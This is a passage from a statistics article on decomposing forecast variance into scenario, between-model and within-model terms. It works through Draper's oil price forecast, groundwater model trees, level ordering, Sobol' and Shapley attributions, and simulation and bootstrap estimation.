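| 11. 2 and 7 together | 0.04 | 48 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 12. High oil price | 0.08 | 59 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
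| All | 1 | 46 | | 356 | 363 | 178 |

The total is 897, against Draper's 895. His table rounds the forecasts to whole dollars, and he estimated the distribution from 100,000 simulated prices.

Scenarios 7 and 9 have a combined probability of only 0.08, but they account for 78 percent of the scenario term and 71 percent of the between-model term. In both, the production capacity of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, drops suddenly in the mid-1980s. In scenario 9, consumers also barely cut back when the price rises. The models' forecasts have a standard deviation of $8 under the reference scenario and $67 under scenario 9. So the 40 percent of the variance that comes from disagreement between models mostly reflects different forecasts of how high the price would go after a collapse in supply. Research into how the models handled ordinary years would have done little to reduce that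 variance.

### An upper tail and a low price

These two scenarios also make the SD a poor guide to how surprising the actual price was, because most of the variance comes from very high prices and the price fell. The actual price of $13 is only 1.1 SDs below the mean of $46, but Draper's simulated distribution has its first percentile at $14, so it gives a price of $13 or less a probability below 1 percent.

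The 90 percent range of the simulated distribution runs from $20 to $92. Its upper end is $41 higher than in the reference scenario, and its lower end is $7 lower. A normal distribution with the same mean and SD would have given a range from about −$3 to $95, and a negative value is impossible here.

Draper calls the actual price of $13 unlikely but "by no means out of the question" in his analysis, since the density there is about one eighteenth of its highest value. He adds that one of the neglected scenarios was rather like what happened. Yet the lowest scenario average in his table, $29 for the optimistic scenario, is more than twice the actual price. How plausible $13 is therefore depends heavily on how large an error one allows around each forecast.

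### The assumed error of a single model

The Energy Modeling Forum did not try to estimate that error, so Draper assumed that its SD was a fixed fraction c of the forecast. He considered values of c from 0.05 to 0.3 and reported the results for 0.25. The within-model variance of 178 is therefore an assumption, and it doesn't distinguish noise from errors in the models' parameters.

Under this rule, the within-model variance is c² times the average squared forecast. The average squared forecast equals the square of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, and that variance is the sum of the scenario and between-model terms:

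within-model variance = c² × (46.08² + 356 + 363) ≈ 2,842 c²

| Assumed SD of a model's error | Within-model variance | Predictive variance | SD of the price | Within-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the forecast | 7 | 726 | $27 | 1% |
| 15% | 64 | 783 | $28 | 8% |
| 25% | 178 | 897 | $30 | 20% |
| 30% | 256 | 975 | $31 | 26% |

If we treat the models' parameters as known, the last column is the share of the variance due to noise. It runs from 1 to 26 percent within the range Draper thought reasonable. The SD of the price changes much less, from $27 to $31, because the other two terms make up most of the variance whatever the value of c.

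Dustin and Clarke (2022) conclude from Draper's figures that none of the three terms could be left out, though they lacked the original data to test this. In their other examples, they mostly ask whether a term makes up at least 5 percent of the variance. The within-model variance would fall short of 5 percent for any c below about 0.115, so their conclusion about this term depends on Draper's choice of c = 0.25.

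The choice of error SD matters more for the probability of a very low price. A model two SDs below the average for the optimistic scenario would forecast $19. If the error has an SD of 5 percent, a price of $13 is more than six SDs below that forecast. If it has an SD of 25 percent, $13 is only 1.3 SDs below. The probability of a price as low as the actual one therefore depends heavily on the error term, the smallest of the three.

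Draper argues that all the information needed for his analysis was available in 1980. That is true of the scenarios and the forecasts, but he chose the size of the error himself when the 1986 price was known. A forecaster in 1980 could have estimated it from the models' past errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Draper recommends this kind of check for choosing model weights. The forecaster treats a past date as the present, forecasts the years that followed, and adjusts the weights until the uncertainty of the forecasts matches the size of their errors.

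### Choosing the weights

The weights in the oil example are also judgements and, unlike those in the Challenger analysis, were not updated with data. Draper gave each of the ten models a weight of 0.1 under every scenario because the Forum's summary report treated the models even-handedly. He based the scenario probabilities on how many unusual conditions would have to occur together. The reference scenario has a probability of 0.32, most scenarios with one change have 0.08, and combinations have 0.04. The drop in OPEC production is also a single change, but he gave it 0.04. Raising it to 0.08 and lowering the reference scenario to 0.28 would increase the predictive variance from 897 to 1,036.

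Draper tried other scenario probabilities and found qualitatively similar conclusions. He lists the two sets that differ most from his own, one with less weight on the reference scenario and one with more. The table shows the terms recalculated for both sets, and for a further case that leaves out scenarios 7 and 9 and rescales the other ten probabilities. The within-model variance is again based on an assumed error of 25 percent.

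| Scenario probabilities | Scenarios 7 and 9 | Scenario term | Between-model term | Within-model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper's main set, reference 0.32 | 0.08 | 356 (40%) | 363 (41%) | 178 (20%) | 897 |
| Reference 0.20 | 0.10 | 437 (42%) | 411 (40%) | 183 (18%) | 1,032 |
| Reference 0.49 | 0.06 | 276 (38%) | 288 (40%) | 158 (22%) | 723 |
| Scenarios 7 and 9 left out | 0 | 63 (21%) | 115 (39%) | 118 (40%) | 296 |

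The shares hardly differ between the first three rows, which supports Draper's statement, though the total variance ranges from 723 to 1,032. But all three sets give the two OPEC scenarios a combined probability between 0.06 and 0.10. Leaving out these two scenarios removes two thirds of the variance and makes the error of a single model as important as disagreement between models. The finding that scenarios matter as much as models therefore depends little on the probability of the reference scenario, but it does require giving some probability to a collapse in OPEC production.

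Many people who write scenarios would object to giving them probabilities. Dai and Ye quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which described its scenarios as alternative images of the future and "neither predictions nor forecasts". Without probabilities there is no scenario term and no overall predictive variance, only a separate variance for each scenario. A reader who must make one decision will then probably weight the scenarios informally. Those who relied on the Forum's reference case, for example, in effect gave it a probability of one.

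### Trees of groundwater models

Hydrologists later used the same formulas for groundwater. A groundwater model depends on assumptions about the shape of the rock layers, the flow across the boundaries of the area and how much rain soaks in, and data from a handful of wells may not be enough to tell which assumptions are right. In 2008, Rojas and Feyen showed with a hypothetical aquifer that sixteen measurements of water level were too few to tell the competing models apart, although the models predicted considerably different flows in and out. Disagreement between the models contributed up to 30 percent of the total uncertainty.

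In *Application of a multimodel approach to account for conceptual model and scenario uncertainties in groundwater modelling*, Rojas, Kahunde and colleagues applied Draper's three-term formula to the aquifer under the Walenbos nature reserve in Belgium. They combined three models, which used different amounts of geological knowledge, with three scenarios for recharge, the water that reaches the aquifer from above. To weight the models, they ran each one with many sets of parameters, discarded the sets that fitted the measurements badly, and scored the rest by how well they fitted. Both the choice of model and the choice of scenario contributed significantly to the variance of some of the predicted flows. The choice of model remained important even where the data supported one of the three more than the others.

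The measurements changed the weights of the models but not the probabilities of the scenarios, because Rojas and colleagues assumed that existing data have no bearing on which future scenario will occur. They acknowledge that this is not strictly correct, since estimates of how easily water moves through the ground are correlated with the recharge assumed in the model. Accounting for this correlation would have made it harder to see how well each model explained the data.

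The size of a scenario term also depends on how far apart the analyst places the scenarios. The three Belgian scenarios set recharge at two SDs below average, at average, and at two SDs above. If they had equal probabilities, the variance of recharge would be (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7 times its real value, and the scenario term would be too large by about the same factor if flows respond in proportion to recharge. Probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 would give the correct variance.

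Tsai and Elshall (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian model averaging for hydrostratigraphic modeling*, went beyond two levels. They wanted to map the layers of sand and clay in a faulted aquifer system at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and gave each doubtful part of the model its own level:

| Level | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Data used for calibration | 2 |
| Variogram, a curve for how the ground varies with distance | 3 |
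| Whether the same geological statistics hold throughout the area | 2 |
| Description of the faults | 2 |

Taking one option from each level gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 models. These models are the tips of a tree, with a set of branches at each level. The weight of a branch is the sum of the weights of the models on it, so the tree shows the support for each option and for each complete model.

A smaller tree shows how the variances pass from the tips to the trunk. Suppose a hydrologist forecasts the water level in a well, in metres, and is unsure about the boundary of the aquifer (two options) and its structure (two options):

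| Boundary | Structure | Weight | Mean forecast | Within-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0.1 | 18 | 2 |

Boundary 1 has a total weight of 0.6, of which structure A has two thirds. The mean forecast on that branch is 11 metres. The variance between its two structures is 2/3 × 1/3 × 3² = 2, and adding the within-model variance of 1 gives a total variance of 3. The same calculation for boundary 2 gives a mean of 15 metres and a total variance of 3 + 2 = 5.

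At the trunk, the total variances of the two branches average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the variance between the branch means is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 3.84. The predictive variance is the sum, 7.64. Of this, 3.84 comes from the boundary, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 from the structure and 1.4 from within models. The boundary is the largest source of uncertainty overall, but these three terms do not show that if boundary 2 were right, the structure would account for 3 of the remaining variance of 5.

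Tsai and Elshall use the between-model variance at each level to rank the sources of uncertainty. In *Constructive epistemic modeling of groundwater flow*, Elshall and Tsai (2014) built another tree of 24 models, with levels for the method of reconstructing the geology, the slope of the layers and two boundary conditions. They recorded the weight, the prediction and the within-model, between-model and total variance at every branching point. They argue that such a tree is mainly for learning about the model, and that using it only to average the candidates would waste it.

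The largest of the Baton Rouge trees concerns salt in the city's groundwater. In *A hierarchical Bayesian model averaging framework for groundwater prediction under uncertainty*, Chitsazan, Tsai and colleagues (2015) calibrated 180 models on water levels from 1990 to 2004 and predicted chloride concentrations from 2005 to 2029. Uncertainty about the model's components contributed much more variance than parameter uncertainty, and an analysis of the single best model would have counted only the latter.

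Most models in such a tree share components with many of the others, which complicates the choice of prior weights. In the two-model example from the first section, models A and B forecast 10 and 16 and have equal weights. Adding a copy of A and giving all three models a weight of one third moves the mean forecast from 13 to 12 and lowers the predictive variance from 19 to 16, although the copy contains no new information. Haoxin (2026), in *Prior weight dilution in Bayesian model averaging for groundwater modeling*, measured the correlations between models and reduced the prior weights of those that closely resembled others. This improved the averaged predictions in one snowmelt case and two groundwater cases, of which two were real and one was synthetic. The ten oil models may have needed a similar correction, since equal weights count a shared assumption once for every model that makes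 it.

The weights also depend on the analyst's goal. *Bayesian model weighting*, which compares several schemes on a groundwater problem, finds that Bayesian model averaging in effect searches for the single best model, with averaging as a safeguard until the data can identify it. Stacking instead chooses weights that make the combined forecast predict held-out data well. Dustin and Clarke's 2022 paper shows that the formula with K + 1 terms also holds for stacking weights. The two methods can weight the same models differently, which usually changes both the total variance and the term for each level.

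## How the order of the levels changes the shares

In Draper's oil forecast, the scenarios are above the models, and in each groundwater tree, one uncertain part of the model is above another. Changing the order generally changes each level's share of the same predictive variance, so a statement such as "scenarios contribute 40 percent" depends on where the analyst put the scenarios in the order.

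### One variance, two splits

Suppose a forecast of next year's growth in electricity demand, in percent, depends on a scenario S (0 for a weak economy, 1 for a strong one) and a model M (also 0 or 1). The mean forecast is 4S + 2M, and the noise variance is always 2.6. The forecaster finds model 1 more plausible in a strong economy, so S and M agree with probability 0.8:

| S | M | Probability | Mean forecast |
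|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 6 |

The overall mean is 3. The explained variance, which is the variance of the four mean forecasts, is 0.8 × 3² + 0.2 × 1² = 7.40. Adding the noise variance gives a predictive variance of 10.

With S at the top, the forecast averages 0.4 in a weak economy and 5.6 in a strong one. Both are 2.6 away from the overall mean, so the term for S is 2.6² = 6.76. Within each scenario, the two models have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and forecasts 2 apart, so the term for M is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.64. With M at the top, the two models' forecasts average 0.8 and 5.2. By the same steps, the term for M is 2.2² = 4.84 and the term for S is 0.8 × 0.2 × 4² = 2.56.

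| Order | Term for S | Term for M | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S first | 6.76 | 0.64 | 2.60 | 10 |
| M first | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.60 | 10 |

The choice of model accounts for 6 percent of the predictive variance in one order and 48 percent in the other.

Dustin and Clarke call the fixed total a conservation law. The noise term is also the same in both orders. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that it is the average of Var(Y|S, M) over all combinations of S and M, so the order of averaging does not matter.

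The law requires both orders to use the same joint probabilities. With M first, the forecaster needs the probability of each scenario given the model, which follows from the table by Bayes' rule. Treating S and M as independent would give a different joint model, with an explained variance of 5 rather than 7.40.

### Dependence and interaction

If S and M were independent, S would contribute 4² × 0.25 = 4 to the variance and M would contribute 2² × 0.25 = 1, in either order. Because they tend to agree, their effects reinforce each other, and the covariance adds 2.40. The term for whichever level comes first includes all of this 2.40, plus the part of the other level's variance that is predictable from the first. That part is 36 percent here because the correlation between S and M is 0.6. With S first, its term is therefore 4 + 2.40 + 0.36 = 6.76.

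Moving from second place to first raises the term for S by 4.20, and the same move raises the term for M by 4.20. The two changes are equal for any pair of levels, because the total is fixed. Their common value is

Var(E[Y|S]) + Var(E[Y|M]) − Var(E[Y|S, M])

which one can think of as the overlap between the levels.

Order can matter even when the levels are independent. Let S and M be two independent fair coins, and let the mean forecast be +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The explained variance is 1. Knowing S alone leaves the average forecast at zero, so if S comes first, its term is 0 and M's is 1. If M comes first, the two terms swap. The overlap is −1. Order matters here because the levels interact, meaning that the effect of one on the forecast depends on the other.

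When the levels are independent, the overlap is never positive, so a level's term is never larger in first place than in second. Dependence can raise or lower the overlap. If S and M in the electricity example differed with probability 0.8, their effects would partly cancel, and the explained variance would be only 2.60. The term for S would be 1.96 in first place and 2.56 in second.

Interaction makes a large difference in the oil forecast. The ten models have equal weights under every scenario, so the scenarios and models are independent, but the models disagree much more under some scenarios than under others. If the models came first instead of the scenarios, each model's forecast would be its average over the twelve scenarios. The SD of these averages cannot exceed $13.5, the average of the SDs of the models' forecasts within each scenario. The term for the models would therefore be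 at most 13.5² ≈ 182 instead of 363, and the term for the scenarios would rise from Draper's 354 to at least 535. The scenarios' share of the variance would rise from about 40 percent to about 60 percent or more, and the models' share would fall from about 40 percent to about 20 percent or less.

In the Challenger analysis the order hardly matters. Chaudhuri and colleagues calculated both splits of their total of 0.0953:

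| Order | Within models | Variables | Link functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link functions first | 0.0721 | 0.0168 | 0.0064 |
| Variables first | 0.0721 | 0.0182 | 0.0050 |

They conclude that an analyst could use one link function and ignore the others. They let the user choose the cut-off below which a term is negligible. The link functions account for 6.7 percent of the variance in one order and 5.2 percent in the other, so a cut-off of 5 percent would keep them in both orders and a cut-off of 6 percent in only the first.

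### When a term is zero

A zero term suggests that the forecaster could simplify the model by removing a level. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore ask when a zero term in one order of the levels guarantees a zero term in another.

Their first result concerns hyperparameters, which are parameters of the distribution of another parameter. Suppose the flour-filling machine from the earlier example is one of many in a factory. The machines' mean weights vary around an unknown factory average ν with a variance of 4, and the forecaster's prior for ν also has a variance of 4. The noise variance is 4 as before. Once the machine's own mean μ is known, ν carries no further information about the next bag, so its term is zero if μ comes first. If ν comes first, its term is positive:

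| Bags weighed | Order | Term for μ | Term for ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | μ first | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | ν first | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | μ first | 0.421 | 0 |
| 9 | ν first | 0.400 | 0.021 |

Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove, for normal distributions, that learning the hyperparameter ν leaves at least as much variance in the prediction as learning the parameter μ. On average this holds for any distributions, because knowing ν alone explains no more variance than knowing both, and knowing both explains no more than knowing μ alone.

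The second result assumes posterior independence, so the two levels are independent given the data. A level whose term is zero in second place then also has a term of zero in first place. This is because if the mean forecast does not change with M at any value of S, averaging over S with weights that do not depend on M cannot make it change with M. The converse is false. In the two-coin example, a coin's term is zero in first place, but the same coin gets all of the variance in second place. The result can also fail without independence, as with the hyperparameter ν, whose term is zero in second place and positive in first.

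Chaudhuri and colleagues use a normal model with unknown mean μ and precision (the reciprocal of the variance) to show how much the prior matters. Under the usual prior, as in the flour example, changing the precision does not change the mean forecast, so the precision term is zero in both orders. This is true even though μ and the precision are not independent given the data, so posterior independence, while sufficient for the result, is not necessary.

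Now suppose that the prior variance of μ is fixed at 4. Nine bags average 5 grams above the prior mean, and given these data the noise variance is equally likely to be 4 or 36. If it is 4, the data get 90 percent of the weight and the estimate of μ is 4.5 grams above the prior mean. If it is 36, the data get half of the weight and the estimate is only 2.5 grams above. The mean forecast now depends on the precision:

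| Order | Term for μ | Term for precision | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ first | 2.2 | 0 | 20 | 22.2 |
| Precision first | 1.2 | 1.0 | 20 | 22.2 |

Even if the precision's term were zero in both orders, that would not justify treating the precision as known. The term measures only how much the precision changes the mean forecast, but the precision also determines the noise variance. In this example, fixing the noise variance at 4 would cut the predictive variance from 22.2 to 4.4.

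Removing a level with a small term can also change the other terms. In one version of their paper, Dustin and Clarke split the variance of the Challenger forecast into 0.054 within models, 0.099 for the choice of variables and 0.003 for the link function. They then dropped the link function as a level and used the logit throughout. The total fell only from 0.155 to 0.152, but the within-model variance rose to 0.088 and the term for the variables fell to 0.064, which reversed their ranking. The link-function term was small because the average forecasts under the three link functions were close, but the sources of the variance could still differ from one link function to another.

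### How many ways to split

The analyst can also leave a level out of the split or merge several levels into one. For the electricity forecast this allows five expansions:

| Levels in the split | Terms |
|---|---|
| S only | 6.76 + 3.24 |
| M only | 4.84 + 5.16 |
| S and M as one level | 7.40 + 2.60 |
| S, then M | 6.76 + 0.64 + 2.60 |
| M, then S | 4.84 + 2.56 + 2.60 |

In the first two rows, the last term combines the noise with the level that was left out.

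For K levels, Chaudhuri and colleagues count the expansions by choosing m levels to include, dividing them into u groups and putting the groups in order:

number of expansions = Σₘ Σᵤ u! · C(K, m) · G(m, u)

Here m runs from 1 to K and u from 1 to m. C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m levels out of K, and G(m, u) is the number of ways to divide them into u groups. The formula gives 5 expansions for two levels, 25 for three and 149 for four. It covers only expansions that apply the law of total variance to the average variance at each step, as those in the last section do. Dustin and Clarke describe the five expansions for two levels as equivalent mathematically but not statistically.

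### Choosing an order

Sometimes one level only makes sense inside another, as parameters do inside models. Dustin and Clarke note that the mathematics also allows the reverse order, but that this is not the natural way to think about the problem. The mean and precision of a normal distribution are not nested in this way, and they regard both orders as sensible. Both orders also make sense for scenarios and models when every model runs under every scenario.

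If the levels are not nested, the order should depend on the question. The term for S in first place, 6.76, is how much the variance would fall on average if the forecaster learned only the scenario. The term for S in last place, 2.56, is how much variance the scenario would still cause if everything else were known.

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how the uncertain inputs of a computer model affect its output, have standard names for these quantities. Dividing each by the explained variance gives the Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol':

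first-order index of S = Var(E[f|S]) / Var(f)

total index of S = E[Var(f|M)] / Var(f)

where f is the mean forecast given S and M. With more levels, the total index conditions on all of them except S. Using the outcome Y in place of f in the numerator of the total index would add the noise to it. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, warn that even an irrelevant input would then seem to matter.

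According to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017), an analyst can tell directly from Sobol' indices which independent inputs are most worth investigating and which can be fixed. The first-order indices of independent inputs sum to at most 1, because they leave out interactions. The total indices sum to at least 1, because they count each interaction once for every input involved. Neither rule holds for dependent inputs. In the electricity example, the first-order indices sum to 1.57 and the total indices to 0.43. If S and M always agreed, both total indices would be zero, because knowing one level would determine the other. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) therefore cautions against reading the indices of dependent inputs as percentages of variance explained.

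### Averaging over the orders

A third approach is to calculate each level's term in every possible order and take the average. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule for dividing the winnings of a group of players among its members. For the electricity forecast it gives

S: (6.76 + 2.56)/2 = 4.66

M: (4.84 + 0.64)/2 = 2.74

which add up to 7.40. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue for these values because they are never negative and always add up to the explained variance, even if the inputs are dependent. An earlier way of extending analysis of variance to dependent inputs could give an input a negative importance. Shapley proved that his is the only rule with four properties:

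- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- The shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game.

The calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many levels, because it requires the explained variance of every group of levels, and K levels form 2ᴷ − 1 groups.

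Averaging hides the reason why the order matters. The two coins each get a Shapley value of 0.5, as would two independent levels that each added 0.5 to the variance without interacting:

| Example | Each level in first place | Each level in last place | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins that must match | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two independent additive levels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Learning one coin would not reduce the expected variance, but learning one of the additive levels would halve it. The first two columns show this difference, but the Shapley value does not. Similarly, the Shapley value of 4.66 for S differs from both the 6.76 that the forecaster could expect to remove by learning S alone and the 2.56 that S would cause if M were known. Iooss and Prieur likewise find that an analyst cannot use Shapley values to determine which inputs to fix to reach a target variance.

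With three or more levels, a level's Shapley value can lie outside the range between its first-place and last-place terms. In one of Iooss and Prieur's examples, the output is X₁ + X₂X₃, all three inputs have a variance of 1, and only X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If the squared correlation is 0.5, the term for X₃ is 0.50 in both first and last place, but its Shapley value is 0.58. This is because its term in the middle position is zero after X₁ and 1.5 after X₂, which average 0.75.

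A level that the forecast does not use can also get a share. If the mean forecast were 4S, with M still agreeing with S four times out of five, M's term would be 1.44 in first place and 0 in last, so its Shapley value would be 0.72. That is reasonable if the forecaster wants to know what can be learned about the outcome from M, but misleading if the forecaster wants to find levels to remove. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that this problem is nicknamed "Shapley's joke". Their alternative also averages over the orders, but weights them unequally so that an unused level gets nothing. For two levels, it divides the explained variance in proportion to their last-place terms. In the original electricity example, these terms are 2.56 for S and 0.64 for M, so S gets 5.92 and M gets 1.48.

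The two rules can assign very different shares. Cho and Joseph consider an output of X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and X₂ is independent of both. The Shapley value assigns X₃ 20 percent of the variance, while the rule of Herin and colleagues assigns it less than a millionth.

Giving all orders equal weight also ignores any nesting between the levels. Herin and colleagues quote Shapley's description of his values as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a wider family of rules that drop the requirement of equal treatment and let the analyst choose a probability for each order. One member of this family, from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), averages only over the orders that agree with what the analyst knows about cause and effect. The same can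 be done for nested levels. Three of the six possible orders of scenarios, models and parameters put the models above their parameters. Averaging over those three would respect the nesting without requiring the analyst to decide whether scenarios or models come first.

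## Estimating the terms from data and simulations

The flour and helpline examples had a formula for every term, and Draper published the averages needed to split the variance of the oil price. Most forecasts have neither formulas nor published averages, so the analyst has to estimate the terms by simulation. Simulation adds its own errors, which affect some terms more than others.

### Nested simulation

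The simulation works down through the levels:

1. Draw a scenario from the scenario probabilities.
2. Draw several models, using the model weights for that scenario.
3. For each model, draw several sets of parameter values from its posterior distribution.
4. With the scenario, model and parameters fixed, simulate n outcomes and record their mean and variance.
5. Go back to the first step, and repeat for many scenarios.

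The average of all the recorded variances estimates the noise term. The variance of the recorded means within each model, averaged over models, estimates the parameter term. Averaging the recorded means within each model gives that model's mean forecast. The variance of these forecasts within each scenario, averaged over scenarios, estimates the between-model term. Averaging the forecasts within each scenario gives the scenario averages, and their variance estimates the scenario term.

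If there are only a few scenarios and models, the analyst can run every combination and weight the results instead of drawing scenarios and models at random. The analyst can also skip the fourth step if the model gives the mean and variance of the outcome directly. Chaudhuri and colleagues could skip it in their Challenger analysis because their target was a probability, but they still used ten million draws of the link function, variables and coefficients.

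### Too few runs per model

Climate and groundwater models can take days to run, so an analyst may have only a few runs of each. Suppose five models are a random sample of those experts might have built, and the analyst runs each one five times. Each model's outcomes have a variance of 100, and the true variance between the models' means is 30.

The average of five runs differs from the model's true mean by chance. Applying the law of total variance to the average Ȳ of n runs, with V as the model M, gives

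Var(Ȳ) = Var(E[Y|M]) + E[Var(Y|M)]/n

which is 30 + 100/5 = 50. The raw variance of the averages is therefore too large by 20, and it would be about 20 even if the models agreed perfectly. The analyst would attribute 50/150, or 33 percent, of the variance to disagreement between models, when the true share is 30/130, or 23 percent.

The correction is to subtract the expected excess:

between-model term = raw variance of the averages − (average variance within models)/n

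Both variances on the right must be sample variances, which divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of values. If the models are instead a complete list with known weights wᵢ, the weighted variance of the averages is too large by Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)σᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of runs of model i. For five equally weighted models, this excess is 16 instead of 20.

With more levels, each raw variance contains errors from every level below it. If the analyst draws K sets of parameters for each model and simulates n outcomes for each set, the raw variance of the model means includes an extra 1/K of the parameter term and 1/(Kn) of the noise term.

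The corrected estimate is right on average but can be far off in a particular case. The variance of m values from a normal distribution has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(m − 1)), which is 71 percent for five models. In the example, the corrected estimate has a mean of 30 and an SD of 36. About one time in five it comes out negative, which is impossible for a variance. More runs of the same five models help only a little:

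| Models | Runs of each | Expected raw variance | Expected corrected estimate | SD of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 100 | 31 | 30 | 22 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 7 |

The last two designs both use 500 runs, but running many models a few times each gives a much better estimate, provided the analyst applies the correction and can find that many models.

The 71 percent applies only if the five models are a sample from a wider class. A forecaster who treats them as the complete list, as Draper did with the ten oil models, needs only enough runs to determine each model's mean. If the oil models were instead a sample, the estimated variance between their forecasts under each scenario would have a relative SD of 47 percent.

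### Weights from held-out data

The terms also depend on the model weights. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, which can be calculated only if the model assigns a probability to the observed data. Many machine-learning methods do not do this, so Dustin and Clarke use stacking in most of their examples. They divide the data into parts, usually five, and predict each part with models fitted to the others. They then choose the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that minimize the squared error of the combined prediction.

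They cite a result by Zhang and Liu (2022) that the weight of the true model approaches one as the data accumulate, if the true model is on the list. If it is not, the two methods can behave very differently. Suppose two models forecast 10 and 16 for every outcome, the outcomes really average 12, and both models have the correct noise variance. Bayesian model averaging ends up giving all the weight to the first model. Stacking settles on weights of 2/3 and 1/3, since these give a combined forecast of exactly 12:

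| Method | Mean forecast | Between-model term | Variance the forecaster reports | Actual expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 10 | 0 | noise | noise + 4 |
| Stacking | 12 | 8 | noise + 8 | noise |

The Bayesian forecaster is overconfident. The stacked forecast has the right mean, but its variance is too large and more data will never reduce it. This is because the weights that give the best combined mean are not the probabilities that each model is right. A version of stacking that chooses weights by scoring the whole predictive distribution would penalize the excess variance.

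### Testing whether a term matters

Dustin and Clarke want to know which terms are small enough to drop. They first tried comparing one term with another, as in ordinary analysis of variance, but their tests either always rejected or never did. They settled on a test of whether a term's share of the total is below a chosen cut-off τ. The test uses the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing from the existing data with replacement. In outline:

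1. Draw a new data set of the original size, refit the models, recompute the weights and calculate the term's share of the variance.
2. Do this B times. Let z̄ be the average share and SE its standard error, and calculate t = (z̄ − τ)/SE.
3. Shift the B shares so that their average is exactly τ. Draw many samples of size B from them and calculate t for each.
4. The p-value is the proportion of these values that are at or below the original t.

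A small p-value means that the share is below τ, so the analyst can drop the term. Otherwise the term stays in.

The p-value depends on the number of resamples, B, which the analyst chooses. The standard error of the average share shrinks as B grows, so with enough resamples the p-value is near 0 whenever the average share is below τ and near 1 whenever it is above. The p-value therefore depends mainly on how precisely the average share is calculated, and much less on how strong the evidence in the data is. Most of the p-values that Dustin and Clarke report are close to 0 or 1.

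One of their simulated examples shows a further problem. It has 50 observations and 100 predictors, only five of which matter, and it averages five regression methods that shrink coefficients towards zero. Nearly all the stacking weight goes to the lasso (0.74) and the elastic net (0.25). The variance is 2.39 within methods and 0.58 between them, so the between-method term is 20 percent of the total. Yet the test rejects the hypothesis that this share is 9 percent or more, with a p-value below 0.01, and Dustin and Clarke conclude that an analyst with a cut-off of 9 percent could ignore the term.

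For the test to give this result, the bootstrap shares must have averaged less than 9 percent, although the share in the original data is 20 percent. Using the lasso alone, as they suggest for a cut-off of 10 percent, would also cut the variance by far more than either figure, from 2.97 to 1.02, or about 66 percent. The cut is this large because the elastic net's forecast has a variance of 6.73 and accounts for most of the variance within methods.

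### How the shares change with more data

Dustin and Clarke also applied the method to a data set of 21,263 superconductors. The aim was to predict the temperature, in kelvins, at which a material starts to superconduct from 81 of its physical and chemical properties. They averaged five types of model: linear regression, a neural network, projection pursuit regression, a support vector machine and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Each model's predictive distribution was normal, with a variance equal to the variance of its residuals plus a bootstrap estimate of the error in its forecast. They fitted the models first to 499 materials and then to 21,262, and each time predicted one more:

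| Materials used for fitting | Within-model variance | Between-model term | Total | Between-model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 135.85 | 262.23 | 398.08 | 66% |
| 21,262 | 166.57 | 7.16 | 173.73 | 4% |

With the smaller sample, the test could not reject any reasonable cut-off. With the full data, the p-value was 0.16 for a cut-off of 5 percent and 0.03 for 6 percent. Dustin and Clarke used only 50 resamples because of the computing time, and they expected that more would bring the cut-off down to about 5 percent. By a normal approximation, taking 200 resamples of the same data, with the same average, would lower the p-value for the 5 percent cut-off from 0.16 to about 0.02.

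The fall from 66 to 4 percent is consistent with the expectation that more data reduce the differences between models' predictions, but each row describes the forecast for a single material. Predictions may differ much more for an unusual compound than for a common one, so the choice of material could explain some of the fall. Averaging the terms over many held-out materials would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the material.

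The within-model variance rose with more data, although parameter uncertainty should have fallen. One likely reason is that Dustin and Clarke estimated the noise from residuals on the same data used to fit the models. A flexible model can fit a few hundred observations so closely that its residuals understate the noise. Projection pursuit regression had a variance of 57 with 499 materials and 184 with the full data. With 499 materials, its 95 percent intervals contained the outcome only 26 percent of the time.

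In a second experiment, they simulated data from a logistic model with ten predictors, of which four had an effect. They then split the variance between the link function, the selection of variables and the remaining variance within models:

| Observations | Within models | Selection of variables | Link function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 50 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 120 | 77% | 4% | 19% |

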